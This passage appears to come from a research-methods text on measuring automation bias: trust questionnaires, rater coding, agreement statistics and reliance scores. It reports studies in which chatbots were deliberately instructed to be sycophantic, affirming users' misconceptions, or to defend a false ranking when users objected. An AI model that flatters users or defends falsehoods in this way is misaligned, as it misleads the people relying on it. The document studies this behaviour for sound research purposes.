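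McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of items but averaged all 12, partly because the overall alpha was 0.94 or higher. This is a weak reason, since two correlated groups can produce a high alpha together. They also argue that the second group may only reflect the negative wording of its items. Scharowski and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, because positive feelings were moderately related to trust but only weakly related to distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two relationships should have been similarly strong. Keeping two scores seems better, because a researcher can still combine them later.

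McGrath and colleagues made a three-item short form for studies that need frequent ratings. The items are about being confident in the AI assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. The alpha was 0.97 in both studies that tested the form, each with about 180 people. A value that high may partly mean that the three items are nearly the same question. Scores on the short form differed between good and bad systems and predicted whether people intended to follow the AI, about as well as scores on the full scale did. But participants had only read descriptions of AI systems, and their intentions were also self-reported. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for tests against actual behaviour.

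Neither validation shows that a high trust score means too much trust. The claims aid is right on 15 of 20 claims, and a seven-point scale doesn't show how much trust such an aid deserves. As *Beyond AI Literacy* argues, good judgment depends on whether trust responds to evidence of how the system performs and whether the person's actions suit the risk. In Scharowski and colleagues' videos, the evidence was hard to miss because the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. In the claims study, a participant who never opens the policy tab to check the aid sees none of its failures, so her trust may stay high.

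A single item is the quickest way to ask about trust, control or anything else, but a researcher cannot compute alpha from one item and has to estimate its reliability from repeated answers. In the balloon experiments, random errors in a single rating mostly cancel out over 120 balloons, but they cannot cancel out when a participant gives only one answer at the end of a session.

Kohn and colleagues criticise researchers for inventing new trust measures without validating them, and Scharowski and colleagues add that results from home-made items are hard to compare across studies. Scharowski and colleagues nevertheless used a single item to check that people found the self-driving car riskier than the chatbot, because there was no suitable questionnaire. That seems reasonable for a simple check on how people saw a video. McGrath and colleagues planned to validate a single-item measure of trust,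 and the single trust question described earlier agreed well with an established scale, although agreement with a trust scale can only show that an item measures trust.

### What low felt control can mean

Even with a well-made control scale, it can be unclear whether a low rating indicates more automation bias or less. Suppose three participants in the claims study all rate their control over the decisions 2 out of 7. Amira accepted every recommendation without opening a file, and she gave a low rating because the aid made her decisions. In her case, low felt control is a sign of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* supports this reading by treating both omission and commission errors as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the psychologist to the AI.

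Ben doubted from the start that he could judge insurance claims, and this doubt helped to cause his over-reliance on the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which less confident people sought more advice. Confidence in one's ability is not quite the same as perceived control, but someone who doubts that he could do better than the aid may also feel that he has little influence on the result.

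Carla used a version of the software in which a supervisor had to approve every rejection of the aid's advice. She opened all the files and spotted the errors, but the supervisor refused her rejections each time. When she answered 2, she was accurately reporting a badly designed system, and calling her biased would blame her for the design.

The behavioural record distinguishes Carla from the other two because it shows that she checked the files and tried to overrule the aid. Without a recording, the researchers could compare ratings between versions of the software. If careful and careless participants alike report little ability to intervene in one version, the design is the likely cause. The facets also help, because Amira should rate her ability to intervene high and her authorship low, while Carla should rate her ability to intervene low.

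Amira and Ben are harder to tell apart, since both accepted the aid's errors and gave their ratings afterwards. Asking about control before the first recommendation would show whether low ratings come before over-reliance, although the question might affect how participants work. An experiment would give better evidence. The researchers could raise the sense of control of randomly chosen participants, perhaps by letting them practise overruling the aid, and then count how many wrong recommendations each group accepts. The practice might also teach people to find errors, so the comparison group would need the same amount of practice on the files without overruling the aid.

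All three explanations can be true of the same person. If Carla's supervisor keeps turning her down, she may stop opening the files, and her accurate feeling of powerlessness then becomes a cause of over-reliance. High ratings of control are no easier to interpret, because slower reactions were associated with more reported control in the driving study described earlier.

### What a scale of automation bias would have to show

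There does not seem to be a validated questionnaire for automation bias itself, but published scales measure related things. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) develops a scale for different types of reliance. *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues) responds to worries about student over-reliance with a scale that includes "loss of control" as a dimension. The phrase presumably refers to control over one's use of AI, and a student can use AI compulsively while still checking everything it produces. *Beyond AI Literacy* recommends keeping measures of reliance, trust and dependence separate, and measures of automation bias should be kept separate too.

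A scale for automation bias would need items about what people do when evidence available to them contradicts the aid. It would also have to separate the weak and strong forms that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. "I accepted recommendations without opening the file" fits the weak form, and "I followed the aid even when the file contradicted it" fits the strong form. Items for the weak form have to be about checking, because people cannot report errors they never noticed.

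The items would then have to keep a stable structure in a new sample, give similar scores when the same people answer again, and be distinct enough from existing scales of trust and complacency potential. Meeting these requirements would not yet show that the score is related to automation bias.

A questionnaire score that measures automation bias must predict over-reliance on the aid. In the claims study, high scorers should accept more of the five wrong recommendations than low scorers do. The two groups should hardly differ on the 15 correct ones, since people who check the file will usually agree with the aid. If high scorers accept more of both, the scale measures general compliance. The score should also predict errors less well in the unaided group. If it predicts them equally well, high scorers may just be poor judges of insurance claims.

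The prediction should also hold for a different task and group of people, such as physicians reading scans. Until a questionnaire passes these tests, researchers should name its scores after the content of its items, such as felt authorship or reluctance to monitor.

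## Coding behaviour with third raters

The 60 people who use the aid in the claims study make 1,200 decisions, and the researchers have a recording of each one. A third rater must code every decision so that another rater, working alone from the same codebook, would choose the same code. The codes describe only what participants did. Raters don't judge how responsible a participant was, because observers may see responsibility differently from the person who acted.

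### The unit and the record

Researchers first choose a unit, the stretch of behaviour that receives one code. In the claims study, the unit is a single decision, because every claim ends with a click. Work without clear decisions, such as watching a display, is easier to code in time slices of perhaps 30 seconds, although a slice can cut an action in half. Giving one code to a whole session is quick, but a rating of "fairly careful" would hide that a participant checked her first six claims and none of the other 14. Small units are usually safer because researchers can combine them later but can't split a session rating.

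The record limits what raters can code. A screen capture shows which tabs a participant opened, and a camera shows whether she was looking at the screen. A log gives exact times for clicks and key presses but little context. A transcript contains only what the user and the chatbot wrote. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used transcripts to classify how users replied to chatbot answers in 489,283 exchanges. A user who looked an answer up elsewhere, found it correct and carried on counts as accepting it, just like a user who never checked. The claims study combines screen capture with a log, so raters can see the context and don't have to time anything themselves.

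### The codebook

A first draft of the codebook for the claims study might include these two codes:

| Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without opening the file | The participant submits the aid's recommendation and has opened neither the policy nor the accident report. | She reads the recommendation, waits four seconds and submits it. |
| Checked, then accepted | The participant keeps the policy or the accident report open for at least three seconds, then submits the aid's recommendation. | She opens the policy, scrolls to the dates, goes back and submits the recommendation. |

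Suppose a participant opens the policy, closes it after one second and accepts the recommendation. One rater might choose the first code because she can't have read anything, and another might choose the second because she did open the policy. The researchers can prevent this disagreement with a rule that an opening of less than three seconds counts as no opening. They can set the limit by timing how quickly people in a pilot study find the date. The log records the actual number of seconds, so they can test later whether a different limit would change the results.

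Another difficult case is a participant who opens only the accident report when the lapsed date is in the policy. She checked something, but could not have found the error there. The code "checked, then accepted" is correct, and a separate note of which tab she opened distinguishes her from someone who had the lapsed date on the screen and accepted anyway. Only the second person might be showing the strong form of automation bias.

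The codebook also needs codes for participants who overrule the aid, with and without checking, so that every decision fits exactly one code. When an action fits several codes, raters need a rule for which one takes precedence. Biswas and Lin sorted replies into accepting, checking and challenging, with a fourth label for replies that didn't engage with a checkable answer. A reply that asks for a source and also proposes a correction is both checking and challenging, and they code it as challenging. They also warn that a bare "ok" can be too ambiguous to count as acceptance.

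Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among human coders, and between human coders and language models. So when two raters disagree, it makes sense to check the rules for faults before blaming either rater. However, Nakamura and colleagues also point out that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but may miss the concept researchers care about. For instance, two raters will nearly always agree on whether a tab stayed open for three seconds, even if the participant wasn't looking at the screen.

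### Training, blinding and adjudication

Raters should practise on recordings from a pilot study, so that they don't use up the real data. They code the same recordings separately, compare their codes, discuss the differences and amend the codebook. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) followed a similar sequence in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, when they coded what 1,100 people in ten countries wrote about how human a chatbot seemed. Three researchers divided the answers of 100 participants among themselves and drafted a codebook from the themes they found. All three then independently coded the answers of the same 20 participants and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Two researchers tested the finished codebook by independently coding the answers of a separate set of 100 participants.

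The separate test set matters because discussion can raise agreement without improving the written rules. Raters who talk for long enough develop shared habits that another team could not reproduce from the codebook alone. To avoid this, the three human coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study never discussed difficult cases, since the study was meant to compare people with language models that had only the written instructions. A study of behaviour can be less strict if the raters write every settled disagreement into the codebook and then measure their agreement on new recordings.

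Raters should not know a participant's questionnaire answers. A rater who has read that a participant felt fully in control may take a quick click as a sign of confidence, but may see the same click as carelessness if the participant reported little control. The questionnaire and the codes would then agree partly because the rater had used one to produce the other. Raters also shouldn't know which experimental condition a participant was in, as far as the recording allows. In the claims study, a colleague removes names and questionnaire pages from the recordings and shuffles the decisions, so that a rater who has just watched someone accept four claims unread doesn't expect the same on the fifth. Raters can still see whether there is an aid on the screen.

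Two raters then code a share of the decisions independently. In the claims study, both raters code 200 of the 1,200 decisions, drawn from all 60 participants and the whole coding period. The raters don't know which decisions they both code. If they knew, they might code them more carefully and agree more often than they would on the other 1,000.

The researchers calculate agreement from the raters' original codes, before anyone resolves the differences, because this shows how reliable the coding is for decisions that only one rater coded. An adjudicator then uses the codebook to settle each disagreement and records the reason. The adjudicator also shouldn't know the condition or the questionnaire answers, and ideally hasn't coded any of the recordings.

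Adjudication can change a study's conclusions. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when users push back, compared six machine coders with human coders. Four of the six passed the comparison with the original human codes. One author, who was also a coder, then ruled on the human coders' marks, accepting 113 and rejecting 73. No single machine coder passed against the corrected codes. The paper lists as a limitation that the adjudicators were also coders. Researchers should report results from both before and after adjudication, because the two can give very different impressions of the machine coders.

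### Whether raters should know that the aid was wrong

A rater who knows that the aid was wrong on a claim may judge the participant's work on it more harshly. A brief look at the policy seems careless if it ended in a wrong payment, and efficient if the aid was right. The codes would then show less checking on the five planted errors than on the other 15 claims, although the participants did not know which claims these were.

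Nobody can tell whether a decision was over-reliance without knowing the right answer. In the claims study, raters first code whether the participant checked and whether she accepted the aid's answer, and the researchers add the answer key only when the coding is complete. "Accepted without opening the file" then counts as a commission error on the five claims where the aid was wrong, and the researchers can calculate compliance and error tolerance from the combined data.

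Raters may still spot the lapsed policy while watching the screen. The researchers can't prevent this, but they can ask the raters afterwards which recommendations they believed were wrong, and compare the codes for those claims with the codes for the other claims.

Judging the advice separately from the participant's response is harder when the task has no answer key. If a participant writes a program with a chatbot's help, someone with the right expertise has to decide whether each piece of advice was good. One group of raters could judge the advice without seeing what the participant did with it, while another coded the participant's response. This requires more raters, and those who see only half of an exchange may misunderstand it.

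### Coding work with an agreeable and a corrective chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) coded open-ended work of this kind to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each participant worked on improving two programs, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted the quality of wine, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Every participant used an agreeable chatbot for one task and a corrective chatbot for the other.

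Both chatbots ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1. Before each answer, another model with access to the solutions gave the chatbot a list of the participant's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The researchers instructed the agreeable chatbot to affirm the participant's beliefs and never correct them. They gave the corrective chatbot no such instruction, and it tended to point out mistakes. Participants first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to start their questions from these ideas, which gave the agreeable chatbot many misconceptions to affirm.

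The coders began with single events: questions from the participant, answers from the chatbot and changes to the program. They recorded whether each question contained a correct idea, a misconception or neither. They coded each answer as confirming the participant's ideas, correcting them or doing neither, and also as helpful, misleading or mixed. They noted how large each change was and whether it improved the program.

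The coders then grouped the events into chunks, each of which covered the pursuit of one specific goal, such as getting a single feature to work. They gave every chunk one of five codes:

- Over-reliance: the participant followed the chatbot and made a conceptually wrong change.
- Under-reliance: the participant ignored correct advice that would have helped.
- Appropriate reliance on the chatbot: the participant followed the chatbot and made a correct change.
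- Appropriate reliance on oneself: the participant ignored wrong or irrelevant advice.
- Conceptual: the participant asked about an idea or a definition and changed nothing.

One participant asked the agreeable chatbot a question that contained a misconception and received code for an irrelevant fix. The participant spent several more turns trying to get the code to run and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The raters classed this behaviour as over-reliance. Another participant was sure that a model with only six features could not be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely). This participant ignored the corrective chatbot when it disagreed, which the raters classed as under-reliance.

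Over-reliance accounted for 47.4% of the interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. Bo and colleagues used a test designed for counts of separate cases to compare shares of working time. The same 24 people used both chatbots, so a paired comparison would have suited the design better, but the difference is so large that a paired test would probably detect it too. The programs showed a similar difference, with participants achieving an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one.

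However, participants relied on the chatbot, rightly or wrongly, in a similar share of chunks in both conditions, and a similar share of their questions contained a misconception. The agreeable chatbot gave them much more bad advice. The gap between 47.4% and 3% therefore reflects the difference between the chatbots more than a change in how readily people follow advice. That gap is useful to an evaluator choosing between two products, but a researcher measuring automation bias needs to know how often people followed the advice when it was wrong.

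The five codes also don't record whether the participant checked the advice. Someone who tested the chatbot's idea, misread the result and kept the wrong change would receive the same code as someone who pasted it in unread. Participants could rerun the program and see its scores, which gave them some evidence when the advice was wrong. But novices may not have known how to interpret that evidence, so some of the behaviour coded as over-reliance was probably due to inexperience.

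Two researchers built the codebook over several rounds, revising it until their agreement reached the minimum they had set, a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Kappa measures agreement while allowing for chance. In the final round, they compared their codes on six of the 48 task recordings (12.5%). Kappa was 0.67 for the reliance codes and averaged 0.71 across all types of code. These values may be slightly too high, because the researchers stopped revising when agreement passed the minimum and did not report a further test on new recordings.

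The lead coder had designed the experiment, built the chatbots and run the data collection, so was not strictly a third rater. The second coder had observed two of the sessions but had no other part in running the study. Bo and colleagues argue that an outsider might not have understood such complicated sequences of actions. This is plausible, but a coder who expects the agreeable chatbot to mislead people may find over-reliance in its sessions more readily. Blinding would have been difficult because the chatbot's constant agreement revealed the condition. The measured performance of the programs is the best evidence that the coders' expectations did not produce the whole effect.

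The participants' own accounts gave little sign of the difference. Their ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were, and of how far each made them more confident in their own ideas, did not differ significantly. In interviews, 12 of the 24 participants reported no difference between the chatbots, five noticed one but attributed it to something like tone, formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described a difference related to agreeableness. According to the paper's summary, 71% of users detected no differences, but this figure combines the first two groups, so it is the share who missed the sycophancy.

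Participants also rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, felt more engaged when using it and thought they had improved the program more. So they had some sense of how the sessions had gone, even if most didn't connect it with the chatbot's agreeableness. With only 24 participants, the study could have missed modest differences in the other ratings.

### Measuring agreement between raters

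Raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so the percentage of matching codes overstates how reliable they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the level expected by chance and divides it by the most that was possible above that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters in the claims study judge, for each of the 200 double-coded decisions, whether the participant accepted without opening the file. The table shows two possible results. In both, the raters disagree on 40 decisions, and each rater says yes to 20 of those.

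| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 80 | 10 |
| Both raters say no | 80 | 150 |
| Raters disagree | 40 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

When the behaviour is common, each rater says yes to 100 of the 200 decisions. Two raters who said yes at random half the time would both say yes to 25% of decisions and both say no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. With observed agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

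When the behaviour is rare, each rater says yes to 30 decisions, or 15%. If they said yes at random at that rate, they would both say yes in 2.25% of cases (0.15 × 0.15) and both say no in 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85). Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

The lower kappa in the rare case is reasonable, even though agreement is 80% in both cases. At least one rater said yes to 50 decisions, but both said yes to only ten of them. The raters mostly agree about when the behaviour was absent but hardly agree about when it happened, which is what the researchers want to know. Researchers can also calculate agreement on yes and on no separately, as *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) does alongside kappa. In the rare case, agreement on yes is 33% (twice the ten joint yes codes, divided by the raters' 60 yes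 codes in total) and agreement on no is 88%. These two figures are easier to interpret than a single low kappa, and they show where the codebook needs work.

The rare-category problem is likely to affect the most important codes in a study of automation bias. The aid is wrong on a quarter of the claims, so a random sample of 200 decisions contains about 50 planted errors, and participants may have checked and then accepted the aid's advice in only a few of these. The researchers can add extra planted errors to the double-coded decisions without telling the raters, but they should report this, because making a behaviour more common in the sample can raise kappa even if the raters are no better at recognising it. Similarly, the kappa of 0.67 in the chatbot study covers all five reliance codes, so it doesn't show how well the coders agreed on over-reliance, which was very rare with the corrective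 chatbot.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same cases into categories. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, suits studies with three or more raters or with missing codes. Nakamura and colleagues used it for their three human coders. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from how common each code is. Versions for ordered codes treat a mix-up between "brief check" and "thorough check" as less serious than one between "no check" and "thorough check". Alpha doesn't solve the rare-category problem, and for the two results in the table it would be almost identical to kappa.

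When raters give numbers, such as a score from 0 to 100 for how thoroughly a participant read the file, an intraclass correlation is a better choice than kappa or an ordinary correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between participants rather than from the raters and random error. Basic kappa would count scores of 70 and 71 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 10 and 90. An ordinary correlation is too lenient, because it would be perfect even if one rater always scored 20 points higher than the other. Some forms of the intraclass correlation count such a constant gap as disagreement, and researchers should use one of these if different raters score different participants.

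### What action logs can replace

Software can record some behaviour more accurately than any rater. In the claims study, the log records when each tab opened and closed, so raters don't have to agree on it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether logs can also reveal over-reliance as it happens. Their 77 participants worked with a chatbot that gave plausible false information. They ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses.

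The researchers first scored over-reliance from the finished work. For the summary and the trip plan, the score was the share of the planted falsehoods that remained in the participant's answer. For the ranking, it was how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it. The researchers then cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group windows with similar sequences of actions. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed checks for consistency, and 18 of those came from people with clearly high or low over-reliance. Liu and colleagues read typical sequences from these groups and described five patterns:

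| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Did not appear | Scrolling and pausing on the task page at the start |
| Going back to the chatbot's answer | Ranking | Again for each item | Once, then ranking several items independently |
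| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast scrolling, then copying or pasting a long passage | Precise placement of the cursor and small edits |
| Pausing before a new prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then writing and rewriting a question | Did not appear |

A rater who counted every follow-up question as a check would misread the last pattern. Some participants doubted the chatbot's ranking and asked it to explain, for example by objecting that there is no air on the moon. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its false ranking, and these participants eventually followed the ranking. A codebook for any aid that can answer questions should therefore have separate codes for asking the aid and for looking at other evidence.

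The other patterns are plausible signs of over-reliance, but they cannot yet replace raters. Four of the five appeared in only one task, and each ten-second window was assigned the over-reliance score for the participant's whole task. Frequent pasting could also be a response to the 15-minute limit. The researchers had also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might be paid less if they didn't take the experiment seriously. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

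They also used participants' written accounts of their strategies to support their interpretation of the logs. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand the behaviour, but in a study that compares behaviour with self-report, it would have the same effect as showing the raters the questionnaires.

### Language models as raters

Language models can apply a codebook to far more text than human raters could read. Biswas and Lin used the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to label all of their exchanges. To check its labels, they had one human coder judge 650 exchanges without seeing them. The model's precision, the share of its labels of each kind that the coder agreed with, was 81% for "accepting", 89% for "checking" and 92% for "challenging".

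Precision doesn't measure how many cases of a behaviour the model missed. The model labelled about 263,000 replies as accepting. If the human coder would have rejected 19% of them, as in the sample, about 50,000 replies have the wrong label. Many of these could be checks or challenges that the model overlooked, which would make users look less careful than they were. Biswas and Lin acknowledge that they can't estimate this, and that with a single human coder they don't know whether two people would have agreed.

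They describe the test that is still needed, in which at least two people would independently code a sample of replies the model had placed in each category, with extra borderline cases such as corrections phrased as questions. After measuring agreement and adjudicating the differences, the researchers would count how often the model confused each category with each of the others.

Evidence on how well models do in such comparisons is mixed. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three human coders classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Apart from one older and weaker model, the language models agreed with the human coders about as often as the human coders agreed with each other. They also tended to disagree about the same texts as the humans did. One of the 13 models had helped write the codebooks, which might have made the rules easier for language models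 to follow, but the main results held in a further test on three studies with their original codebooks.

*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* reports less encouraging results. It tested whether models could recognise features such as singing in unison in descriptions of rituals. On all six features, the models agreed with each other less than human coders did. The models did best on singing, where human agreement was nearly perfect (kappa 0.92), but their average F1 score was still only 0.57. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. For features on which the humans agreed poorly, the average fell to 0.31. These results may differ from Nakamura and colleagues' because of the choice of models, which included Llama 3.2, or because of the material. In both studies, the models had more trouble where human coders disagreed,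 so a language model is unlikely to apply a vague code reliably.

Even a small human check is worthwhile, as the chatbot study by Bo and colleagues shows. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to confirm that their chatbots differed only when a question contained a misconception. On questions without one, the model rated the agreeable chatbot more validating in 55% of cases and the corrective one in 43%, a non-significant difference. An outside human annotator coded a sample of 15 of these questions and rated the agreeable chatbot more validating in 63% of cases and the corrective one in only 3%. The chatbots probably differed more on these questions than the model's ratings suggested.

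All of these comparisons used text, so they don't show whether a model could code a screen recording of someone handling claims. If the participants talked to the aid or thought aloud, a model could help code the transcripts. The claims researchers could then follow the same order as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 1,100 participants only after people had written the codebook, practised with it and independently coded a test set. They could compare the model's codes with the adjudicated codes for their 200 double-coded decisions, and should report its mistakes on decisions with planted errors separately. A model that is right on 95% of all decisions could still misclassify most of the few in which someone read the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway.

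## Scoring compliance and error tolerance

Once the raters have coded the claims study, the researchers add the answer key and turn each participant's 20 decisions into scores. Suppose participant A follows 13 of the aid's 15 correct recommendations and four of its five wrong ones. Participant B follows all 15 correct recommendations and two of the wrong ones. Both follow the aid on 17 claims and override it on three, but their other scores are very different:

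| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the aid | 85% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations followed (over-reliance rate) | 80% | 40% |
| Excess over the unaided group | 60 points | 20 points |
| Correct recommendations rejected (under-reliance rate) | 13% | 0% |

### Agreement and over-reliance

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the aid's recommendation. In the claims study, this is also the compliance rate, because the aid makes a recommendation on every claim. Researchers can compute it without an answer key, which makes it convenient for real workplaces. However, it doesn't distinguish A from B, and a higher rate isn't necessarily better, since someone who decided every claim correctly would agree with this aid only 75% of the time.

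Accuracy does distinguish the two participants. A got 70% of the claims right, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting every recommendation unread. But accuracy counts two opposite kinds of error together. Four of A's six mistakes came from following the aid and two from overriding it.

The over-reliance rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that a participant follows. It includes mistakes the participant would have made without the aid, so the researchers subtract the unaided group's 20% error rate on the same five claims, leaving an excess of 60 percentage points for A and 20 for B. The excess is more reliable for a group than for one person, because nobody knows which claims A would have got wrong alone. There were also only five planted errors, so B's 20 points amount to a single claim.

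The largest possible excess depends on how hard the cases are. If unaided people get 20% of the claims wrong, an aid can mislead them on at most another 80%. For studies that have no record of people's initial decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) allows for this by dividing the actual difference between the unaided and aided groups by the largest possible difference. A group that behaved like A would have a rate of 75% (60 of 80 points), and a group like B would have 25%. This helps in comparing easy tasks with hard ones.

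Any over-reliance score needs an under-reliance score next to it. Otherwise, a participant who rejected everything the aid recommended would look ideal.

### Switching

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes to the aid's answer. We can't calculate it for the claims study because participants see the aid's recommendation from the start. Suppose that a participant in a two-step version decides each claim alone before seeing the recommendation. She is right on four of the five claims where the aid is wrong, and on 12 of the 15 where it is right. She therefore disagrees with the aid on seven claims. She switches to its answer on two of the four where it is wrong and two of the three where it is right.

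Her switch rate is four out of seven, or 57%. The rate is better evidence of the aid's influence than agreement is, but it counts good and bad switches alike. It also leaves out the claim where she and the aid made the same mistake from the start.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores in 2023 that separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong initial answers that she corrects after seeing correct advice, here two of three (67%). Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct initial answers that she keeps after seeing wrong advice, two of four (50%).

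Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, while ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Twenty had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, at least in part of the study. They conclude that the field has not settled on common measures, and that most studies score isolated decisions rather than following how reliance develops.

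The review's text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but its formula counts only correct initial answers that people changed to incorrect ones, and divides them by all initial disagreements. The participant in the two-step example followed three of five wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 60% by the definition but two out of seven, or 29%, by the formula. Her score under the formula would also fall if she made more initial mistakes on claims where the aid was right, because these would add to the disagreements. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two papers should therefore check each rate's denominator.

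Numerical estimates, such as the share of tumour cells in an image, need a different score, usually weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If she says 20%, the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Researchers should keep the direction of the movement, because the common version uses absolute distances and would also give 0.5 to someone who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the advice.

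### Influence in four medical studies

High agreement with an AI can come from people who already shared its opinion. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed a set of scores to separate this prior agreement from real influence and applied them to four earlier studies of medical diagnosis. In all four, clinicians recorded a decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The paper reports 330 clinicians in total, but its counts for the four studies add up to 314.

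| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Odds of an error without the AI, divided by the odds with it | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Automation bias score | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring score | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

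The influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the clinicians and the AI after the advice, minus the same measure before it. Agreement was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, but the orthopaedists reading X-rays moved towards the AI, while the radiologists reading MRI scans hardly moved. The odds of an error halved in the X-ray study and barely changed in the MRI study. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have missed this difference. The X-ray figures are imprecise because they come from seven people who judged 12 images each.

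The influence index doesn't show whether the movement was for the better, so Campagner and colleagues add two scores for bad responses to advice. The automation bias score compares how often people gave up a correct answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The self-anchoring score compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they corrected it. Both are odds ratios, and a value of 1 means the good and bad outcomes were equally common. The MRI radiologists' self-anchoring score of 6.94 suggests they often ignored correct advice.

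Campagner and colleagues treat an automation bias score below or close to 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. This seems much too lenient. The participant in the two-step example gave up two correct answers after wrong advice and kept two, so her score is exactly 1 even though she gave up half of her correct answers. They don't apply the rule consistently either, since they call the ECG study's score of 0.30 "particularly high". That score means clinicians gave up roughly a quarter of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, which most hospitals would want to know about. As in the pathology experiment, clinicians might have made some of these changes on a second look without any advice.

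Appropriate influence is harder to interpret. It is based on the share of cases in which people responded well to the advice, corrected for chance. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts in her favour only if the advice makes her more confident. A radiologist who is already certain can't become more confident, so the case can't count in her favour. This may partly explain the very low score in the MRI study, where the radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw the advice.

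The overall MRI figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown of the same study by the radiologists' expertise and by whether the AI explained its advice. The automation bias scores of these four groups range from 0.06 to 0.22, so combining them could hardly produce the overall score of 0.02. Their influence indices range from 0.04 to 0.15, so the overall value of zero is also doubtful. The general finding that the radiologists changed few of their answers appears in all four groups and is probably sound.

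### Signal detection

A and B override the aid equally often, but B chooses better occasions to do so, and a good score should reflect that. Signal detection theory provides such a score by separating how well people tell two situations apart from how readily they respond. In the claims study, the signal is a wrong recommendation and the response is an override, so overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit and overriding a correct one is a false alarm.

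*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, gives the standard formulas. H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, negative below that and positive above it. A d-prime of 0 means a participant overrides wrong and correct recommendations equally often, and a higher value means she is better at telling them apart. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to override.

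B never overrode a correct recommendation, so B's false-alarm rate is 0, for which z is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) makes this correction when a rate is 0 or 1. It seems fairer to correct everyone's rates, so that two participants' scores don't differ because of the correction alone:

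| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Corrected hit rate | 1.5 / 6 = 0.250 | 3.5 / 6 = 0.583 |
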